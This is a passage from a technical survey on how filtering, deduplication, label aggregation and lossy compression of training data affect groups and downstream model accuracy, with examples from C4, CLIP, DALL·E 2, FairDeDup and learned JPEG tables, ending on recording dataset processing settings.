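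Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages don't show how often the list removes text about each group. Suppose the four filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about men and 50 of 1,000 about women. At these rates, the word list would have removed 47 sentences about men and 31 about women. The audit is good evidence that sexual vocabulary accounts for a larger share of the flags on women and transgender people, but weak evidence about how much text about them is lost.

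### Text that resembles Wikipedia

Quality classifiers have no word list to inspect, so researchers have to use their scores to infer which kinds of text they rate highly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and matched 968 of the schools with census data. Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

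Higher scores didn't mean better text by other standards. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the assigned question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Students' opinion pieces about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

Subject matter also produced the biggest differences in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had created them. One common set of quality rules removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law. Removal rates by region ranged only from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for Eastern Asia. A filter can still affect groups through subject matter, since people in different occupations and places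 write about different things. Language identification can affect groups more directly, because it can miss the English on mixed-language pages from non-English-speaking regions.

Stricter modern filters can have much larger effects. Deas and colleagues found that pages closest to African American English made up about 0.03 percent of a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009 percent of its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the original share. They also ran 16 filters on web pages in African American English and white mainstream English, and 13 gave the African American English pages lower average scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

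Style alone can change whether a filter accepts a page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. With three current classifiers, between 5 and 7 percent of pages went from rejected to accepted. The study has no data on who wrote the pages, and the rewriting may have changed some of the content. It is still some evidence that a filter could reject useful information because of the way a group writes.

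### Captions that a network can match

Developers often filter image collections with CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to images and texts that match. They keep an image if its vector is close enough to its caption's. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection, and kept the best-matching 30 percent.

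CLIP learned from English captions, and the filter kept 48 percent of the pairs with English text. By the formula, this raises the English share of the collection from 35.5 percent to about 57 percent. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with most other identity terms.

Hong and colleagues used commercial software to label gender in about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Pictures labeled male outnumbered those labeled female by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent afterwards, so the share labeled female fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Pictures labeled Black passed the filter most often, followed by those labeled white and then those labeled Asian, so the filter didn't always work against the smaller group.

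A filter can pass a large share of the pictures of a group and still narrow what those pictures show. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women, while captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men. Hong and colleagues caution that some of these differences may arise because certain websites have better captions, not because CLIP treats the groups differently.

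### Women in DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company measured the effect of a filter and then tried to reverse it. OpenAI had used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible, even though this caused many false alarms. They removed about 5 percent of the training images, most of which broke no rule.

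The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent. Yet when OpenAI prompted a model trained on the filtered data with "a ceo", it produced almost exclusively pictures of men. A model trained on the unfiltered data also produced more men than women, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI gives no counts for this prompt, but the example suggests that a change can be small on average and larger in a particular context. OpenAI suspected that the filters affected women more because the original data showed them in more sexualized contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

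To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered sets to guess which set each came from, and used its answers to calculate a weight for image x:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI gives the example of a collection that is half dogs and half cats. If a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, one third of the remaining images show dogs. A classifier that recognizes only the species would give each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, which restores the even split.

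OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier that could detect only broad categories, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, as all of them were certain to pass the filter. With the weights applied, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared shrank to about 1 percent each. Further training with the weights also brought the filtered model's pictures much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased examples. These tests used GLIDE, an earlier generator, and the goal was only to restore the original proportions, which were themselves unequal.

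For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less strict. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. When most of the removed images are harmless, loosening the filters is better than giving the remaining images more weight, because it restores real images.

### Removing near-duplicate pictures

Removing duplicates can change a group's share of the data because some groups appear in more similar-looking pictures than others. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied SemDeDup, which groups pictures by their CLIP vectors and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates. On a collection with labels for the people shown, SemDeDup reduced the share of people not labeled masculine from 32.9 to 31.9 percent and the share with darker skin from 51.3 to 50.5 percent.

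Researchers used SemDeDup to halve LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and trained CLIP-type models on the full and reduced versions. General accuracy barely changed, but in a test of recognizing 52 kinds of people, such as doctors or dancers, only the gender results clearly pointed toward harm. The average gap between masculine- and feminine-looking people grew from 10.4 to 11.3 points, and the largest gap grew from 30.3 to 34.6. For skin tone, the average gap grew but the largest one shrank, and the gaps between age groups narrowed slightly.

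An alternative method, FairDeDup, considers groups when choosing which near-duplicate picture to keep. The developer lists the groups in ordinary words, and the program keeps the one that best matches the group least represented so far among similar pictures. This reduced the largest gender gap to 29.8 points, slightly below the gap with the full data, but the average gap between middle-aged and younger people rose.

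Deleting data can also improve the balance between groups. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) describes keeping equal numbers of pictures from clusters of men and of women. A generator trained on these pictures produced men and women almost equally often, and its FID was practically the same as with all the data (24.3 versus 24.24).

### Labels as compression

Even when a filter keeps an image, its label can lose information. The software that Hong and colleagues used labels each face "male" or "female", which records at most one bit, and a label chosen from seven racial groups records at most 2.8 bits. As in any codebook, an item that fits none of the entries is still assigned to one of them. A classifier trained on these labels can't learn a category that they don't contain.

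Developers compress opinions in a similar way when several people judge an item and only the majority verdict is stored. Suppose ten people judge whether three comments are offensive, and two of the ten belong to the group that the comments are about:

| Comment | Objections from the group (2 people) | Objections from others (8 people) | Share objecting | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 20% | Acceptable |
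| B | 0 | 2 | 20% | Acceptable |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | Acceptable |

A model trained on the votes receives the same label for all three, so it can't learn that anyone objected to A or B. Storing the share of objections would separate C from A and B. But the model would need the individual answers and some record of who gave them to learn that everyone in the affected group objected to A. More comments of the same kinds, judged by the same ten people, wouldn't replace that information.

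Less information is lost if a different random panel judges each comment. With panels of three drawn from a large population in which 20 percent object, the majority would vote "offensive" in about 10 percent of panels. A model could learn this rate from many similar comments, but it still couldn't tell A from B.

Disagreement of this kind is common in research on filters. Stranisci and colleagues had two students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85 percent, but since both chose to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. Their written reasons also conflicted. They thought some advertisements for sex work treated women as goods, but that removing others would make sex workers less visible. In Deas and colleagues' study, three native speakers of African American English agreed on which texts were stereotypes no more often than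 chance would predict. A majority vote would have given every text a label, but a different panel might have chosen different labels.

### Coarse categories in fairness research

The studies that measure these losses also use compressed labels. Much of the evidence on faces relies on a few racial groups or on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed in the 1970s to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Its first version covered only white skin, and the two darkest levels came later.

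A coarse skin-tone scale can hide a change in skin tone. Suppose skin tone runs from 0 to 60, each of six levels is 10 units wide, and a codec lightens every face by 4 units. If the faces are spread evenly within each level, 40 percent of them move to a lighter level. If they all lie in the middle of a level, none move and the scale shows no change. Qiu and colleagues measured the lightening of African faces in skin types, so the actual lightening could be larger or smaller than the changes in type suggest.

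Finer scales reduce this problem. The Monk scale has ten levels, but a study loses the benefit if it merges them, as Slyman and colleagues did when they compared levels 1 to 4 with levels 6 to 10. More levels also leave fewer people in each, and raters may disagree more often about neighboring levels. Researchers could measure a codec's effect without using levels by comparing the color of the same patch of skin before and after compression. This wouldn't work for a filter, because a deleted picture leaves nothing to compare with the original.

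Measuring a filter's effect on groups requires some way to categorize the data. OpenAI could detect the loss of women from its data only because it counted the words "woman" and "man". Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer race or gender, partly because few people state them on an "about" page and guesses could be wrong. That was a reasonable choice, but their study therefore can't show whether the filters treated men and women differently.

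Noisy labels can still show a difference between groups, but they tend to understate it. If software mislabels 10 percent of each of two equal-sized groups at random, the measured gap in pass rates is 80 percent of the true gap. But the errors may not be random. Hong and colleagues checked their gender result with a second method based on CLIP, the same network that did the filtering, so the method and the filter could share mistakes. The result from the separate commercial software is therefore more convincing.

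### When the effect on groups can be corrected

Developers have good reasons to filter. OpenAI's filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent material when asked for it, and Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list did remove many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. Filtering also improved performance in *TBDFiltering* (2026), where models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection.

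The gain from filtering depends on the model and the test. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a less selective collection, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Using FineWeb-Edu raised the accuracy of a 240-million-parameter model by 5.0 points but lowered that of a 1-billion-parameter model by 4.4 points. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English image-text pairs improved scores on Western-centered tests but harmed results for poorer groups.

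A filter's purpose determines whether its effect on groups is a side effect. Removing sexual images doesn't require removing harmless pictures of women, so OpenAI could correct the imbalance without giving up its aim. A filter that selects text resembling an encyclopedia is harder to correct, because a group's everyday writing may score low on the quality the filter measures. Keeping more of that writing means changing the definition of good text or setting a separate threshold for some kinds of writing.

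Reweighting also works only if enough examples remain. Of FineWeb-Edu's 1.8 billion pages, about 16,000 are classified as closest to African American English. Restoring the share that such pages have in FineWeb would mean counting each one about 30 times, which would add no new vocabulary, subjects or speakers.

Loosening the filters to add more pages would be only a partial solution, because it could let in more imitations of African American English along with genuine writing. Native speakers recognized features of the dialect in some filtered C4 texts, but thought 51 percent of those texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51 percent didn't seem to be written by a person, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of the dialect in choosing the sources, and warn that collecting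 more of their writing without consent could put their privacy at risk.

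## How can compression be fitted to what a model must learn?

For a single known task, the most compact useful version of an item is its label. A photograph of a dog can be reduced to the word "dog", but a model can't learn about breeds from that word. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois et al., 2021) works out how much information an encoder must keep when the future tasks are unknown but certain changes to the input don't affect the answer to any of them.

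### Storing what the changes leave fixed

If the answers to all future questions about a series of coin flips depend only on the number of heads, an encoder can store that number and discard the order. For 1,000 fair flips, the full sequence takes 1,000 bits, while the number of heads has an entropy of about 6 bits.

In general, two inputs are equivalent if they differ only by changes that no task depends on. Let M(x) be a function that gives equivalent inputs the same value and all other inputs different values, as the number of heads does here. An encoder that stores M(X) keeps everything the tasks need. If it stores less, at least one task suffers, because working out M(X) is itself one of the tasks. The lowest possible bit rate is therefore

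Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ = H[X] − H[X | M(X)] − δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable increase in prediction error on any task, measured in bits. In words, the encoder needs the bits that describe the original, minus those that describe only irrelevant changes, minus the permitted error.

Developers can rarely write M down for photographs, so Dubois and colleagues use data augmentation, which applies random changes, such as crops and rotations, that leave the label the same. The encoder receives a changed picture, and training minimizes the bit rate plus a penalty for losing information about the original. In one version, a decoder has to reconstruct the original picture. The other version has no decoder. Instead, a network takes one code and has to pick out, from the codes of many pictures, the one that comes from the same original. Storing the angle of a random rotation would use bits without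 reducing the penalty, so the encoder learns to leave it out.

A wider range of changes allows a smaller code. For handwritten digits, the first version needed 185 bits per picture with mild changes and 79 with stronger ones. When any two pictures of the same digit counted as equivalent, it needed 5.7 bits, close to the 3.3-bit minimum for ten equally common labels.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

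For their best-known result, Dubois and colleagues started from CLIP, whose training treats a picture and its caption as two versions of the same thing. They left CLIP unchanged, trained a small compressor for its vectors, and then trained classifiers on the compressed vectors. An ImageNet picture took 1.49 million bits as a JPEG and about 1,350 bits (169 bytes) as a compressed vector, a 1,104-fold reduction. The classifiers reached 76.3 percent accuracy, about the same as a strong network trained on the pictures themselves.

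The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because CLIP shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and part of the saving comes from that resizing. The code is about the same size for any picture, so on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny, it was only 7 times smaller than a JPEG. For ImageNet, the factor would be about 680 using the mean file size of 112 KiB that Andersen and colleagues give. A test on STL10, another set of small photographs, is easier to interpret. A compressor trained without CLIP made those files 121 times smaller than PNG with no loss of accuracy, while the ordinary WebP format made them 13 times smaller and lost 1.1 points.

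CLIP's codes also worked less well on pictures unlike those people usually caption on the web. Compressing the vectors lowered accuracy on tissue samples from 84.5 to 80.9 percent, and on galaxies the codes were only about 30 percent smaller than WebP files. A successor, *Compression Beyond Pixels* (2025), compresses pictures down to 400 bits each and reports nearly identical captions from the compressed and original vectors. But captions resemble the text CLIP learned from, so they are a fairly easy test.

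Dubois and colleagues also found that no two pictures with different labels received the same code, and took this as evidence that the codes kept all the information needed to predict the labels. This is weak evidence because random 1,350-bit serial numbers would pass the same test. The accuracy of the trained classifiers is stronger evidence.

### Who decides which changes don't matter?

The theorem guarantees nothing for a task that depends on one of the changes the encoder ignores. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that is trained to ignore color and then has to tell red cars from yellow ones. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger random color changes in training left less color information in a network's features, and that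 accuracy at classifying flowers and food fell.

It can be hard to predict which classes will lose accuracy. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that training with random crops lowered accuracy on about 12 percent of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy on cassette players fell by 22 points, and the names of the affected classes had no obvious pattern. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports that augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it by as much as 20 percent on individual classes. Many of these drops involved pictures with more than one correct label, but some were real losses in accuracy.

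Small changes also add up, because in the theory, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A handwritten 6 turned by one degree is still a 6, but after 180 such turns it looks like a 9. Practical methods avoid this by limiting the range of changes, and someone has to choose the limit.

When the data is about people, the choice of what to discard can remove information that distinguishes them. Brightness hardly matters for recognizing cats, but it helps show skin tone in a photograph of a face. A compressor for speech recognition can discard the details that identify a speaker, but a program that identifies speakers uses those details.

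The best choice of speech tokens depends on whether the task needs the original speaker's accent. HuBERT's earlier layers preserve accent best, but to produce speech in a target speaker's accent, Zhong and colleagues used a late layer of a version trained for speech recognition. Listeners rated the match with the target accent at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for an existing method that tries to remove accent with a very small codebook. The word error rate, measured with a speech recognizer, also fell from 8.2 to 5.2 percent.

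In medical images, signs of disease can look like noise. Microaneurysms, an early sign of diabetic eye disease, may be only a few pixels wide in a photograph of the retina. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, therefore avoided blurring their training images, adding noise to them or changing their colors, because each could erase or disguise a microaneurysm. They also limited how much they shrank the images, after finding that a 15 percent reduction took the average microaneurysm from 4.59 to 3.99 pixels. As a result of these choices, their detector coped poorly with sensor noise.

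### JPEG with rounding steps for networks

Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026), in *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, keep the JPEG format and change only its two tables of rounding steps, one for brightness and one for color. Their method, J4D, puts a JPEG encoder and decoder in front of a trained network and adjusts the 128 steps to minimize

loss = prediction error + λ × bit rate.

Rounding hinders training here, as it does in neural codecs. During training, J4D therefore replaces each rounded coefficient with a weighted average of the nearby levels, giving each level ĉ a weight proportional to exp(−α(c − ĉ)²) for a coefficient c. The program also uses these weights as probabilities to estimate the file size. After training, an ordinary JPEG encoder can use the tables with almost identical results.

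Compared with the standard tables, the learned ones have smaller steps for fine patterns and larger steps for coarse ones. The files therefore keep more edges and texture, at the cost of less exact shading. Both J4D and the ordinary JPEGs in the comparison stored color at full resolution, which also helped face recognition under heavy compression. These are some of the results at nearly equal bit rates, in percent:

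| Task and network | Bits per pixel | Ordinary JPEG | J4D | Ordinary JPEG at 7.6 to 10.1 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 40.9 | 52.5 | 63.4 |
| Bird species, ResNet18 | 0.22 | 34.9 | 46.0 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 2.0 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet, MnasNet | 1.9 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Outlining objects, DeepLabv3-MobileNet | 0.26 | 39.9 | 46.2 | 70.1 |

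The score for outlining objects measures overlap with the correct outline. The largest gains, up to 11.6 points, came at very low bit rates, where J4D also lost a lot of accuracy. J4D matched the scores in the last column with 50 to 80 percent fewer bits, but the JPEGs in that column were unusually large compared with ImageNet's own files, which average about 4.6 bits per pixel.

Zheng and colleagues tested J4D only with networks already trained on ordinary pictures, and they never adjusted those networks. The results are good evidence that J4D suits sending pictures to a finished model, but they don't show that it is a good way to store training data. A network trained on ordinary JPEGs at the same bit rate might learn to work without the fine detail, which would reduce J4D's advantage. Zheng and colleagues also compressed pictures only after resizing and cropping them, so the effect on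 full-size archives is unknown.

Tables learned for one network usually beat ordinary JPEG on another, and a shared set of tables for three networks did about as well as separate ones. This is encouraging for stored data, whose future users may choose any network. *SeiT* (2023) provides more direct evidence that training can work on data in a form made for networks. It trains image classifiers on stored tokens that take up about 1.1 kB per ImageNet picture, roughly 1 percent of the usual space.

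### Four strategies

Developers who need to save space can choose among four strategies, or combine them:

| Strategy | Storage | Other costs | Can a later user undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the originals | Highest | Slow to copy and download | There is no further loss to undo |
| Store several fidelities | About the same as the originals with progressive records, more with separate copies | Software that can read the right version | Yes, while the full version exists |
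| Tune the codec to known tasks | Lowest | Training the codec and testing every new task | No |
| Set an error limit for each feature | In between | Knowing how small a difference matters | No, but the largest error in each value is known |

Tuned codecs differ in how useful their output is for other purposes. A J4D file still opens as a picture, but codes made for the internal features of one network generally don't, and *Machines Serve Human* (2025) notes that they can't be turned back into pictures fit for people to view. *You've Seen Enough* (2026) describes a compromise in which training holds the picture at a chosen quality and penalizes any improvement beyond it, so that the codec can use the remaining bits for the task.

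It is often best to keep one set of originals and distribute compact copies. Dubois and colleagues suggest this because their codes may be useless for a task such as outlining objects. If 100 laboratories each need ImageNet, one set of originals and 100 sets of codes take about 1.09 times the space of the originals, while 100 full copies would take 100 times the space. If nobody can keep the originals and the data's future uses are unknown, an error limit is safer than a tuned codec because it doesn't depend on a list of tasks.

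### Testing before deleting

A developer can find out what a reduction would cost by training small models at several settings before deleting anything. Mentzer and Montanari trained models on five amounts of data, from 20 to 100 percent of the pictures, at six compression levels. From the constants of their fitted law, the best file size for a total storage budget s is

L = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × s^(α/(α+β)).

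When the storage budget for food pictures grows tenfold, the best training set has about 5.8 times as many files, each about 1.7 times as large. For small objects in aerial photographs, the best file size hardly depends on the budget, because the error from compression climbs steeply as files get smaller. When storage grew fivefold, the best size rose only from 14.2 to 15.4 kB.

Every comparison should include the originals and repeat the training from several random starts, since small differences can be due to chance. The test data should be compressed as it will be in use. Repeating the main comparison with a larger model is also worthwhile, because a damaging step can look harmless when tested only on a small one. Mentzer and Montanari suggest that model size only adds another term to the error. If so, the best file size would be the same for every model, but they haven't tested this.

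Results need to be reported separately for each task and group. If a class makes up 1 percent of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80 percent to zero, the average drops by only 0.8 points. The test set also needs enough examples of rare cases. An accuracy of 80 percent measured on 30 cases has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a large drop could go unnoticed. Where there are too few cases, a specialist can check whether the important detail is still visible in the compressed versions. It may be simplest to keep those items in their original form. Keeping 1 percent of the pictures at ten times the size of the rest adds only 9 percent to the total size of the dataset.

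A compression setting that works at one site may not work at another. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* tested lung cancer slides at several compression settings and found that the overlap score changed by less than 2 percent up to a compression rate of 10. The slides came from a single institution, and the study presents the rate of 10 as a first estimate, not a clinical guideline.

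### Recording the settings

Later users of a dataset need to know whether it was recompressed, even if it looks unchanged. *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* describes images of tissue slides that were recompressed by software when it converted them to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. People saw no difference, but a network could distinguish the converted images from the originals. If a hospital converted only some of its images, a model could learn that difference as a shortcut.

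A useful record of how data was processed includes the codec and its version, the quantization tables or error limits, the color resolution, and the resizing method. For text, it includes the extractor, the filters and their thresholds. It also includes the order of the steps, any known earlier compression, the test results for each group, and the location of the originals. The file type is not enough to identify the settings, since a JPEG can be saved at quality 5 or 95. A JPEG's header contains the quantization tables from the latest save, but not those from earlier ones.

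The obvious place for such a record is Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing data sets. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 data sets have Croissant descriptions and that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires one with every data set submitted to it. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), the format covers general information such as the license and creators, the location and format of each file, the structure of the records, and machine learning details such as labels and the split into training and test data. That list doesn't include compression settings. Descriptions that hosting sites generate automatically contain only what software can infer from the files, so they would miss most of a data set's compression history. Developers can still include that history in the general description, but a program couldn't reliably check it there.
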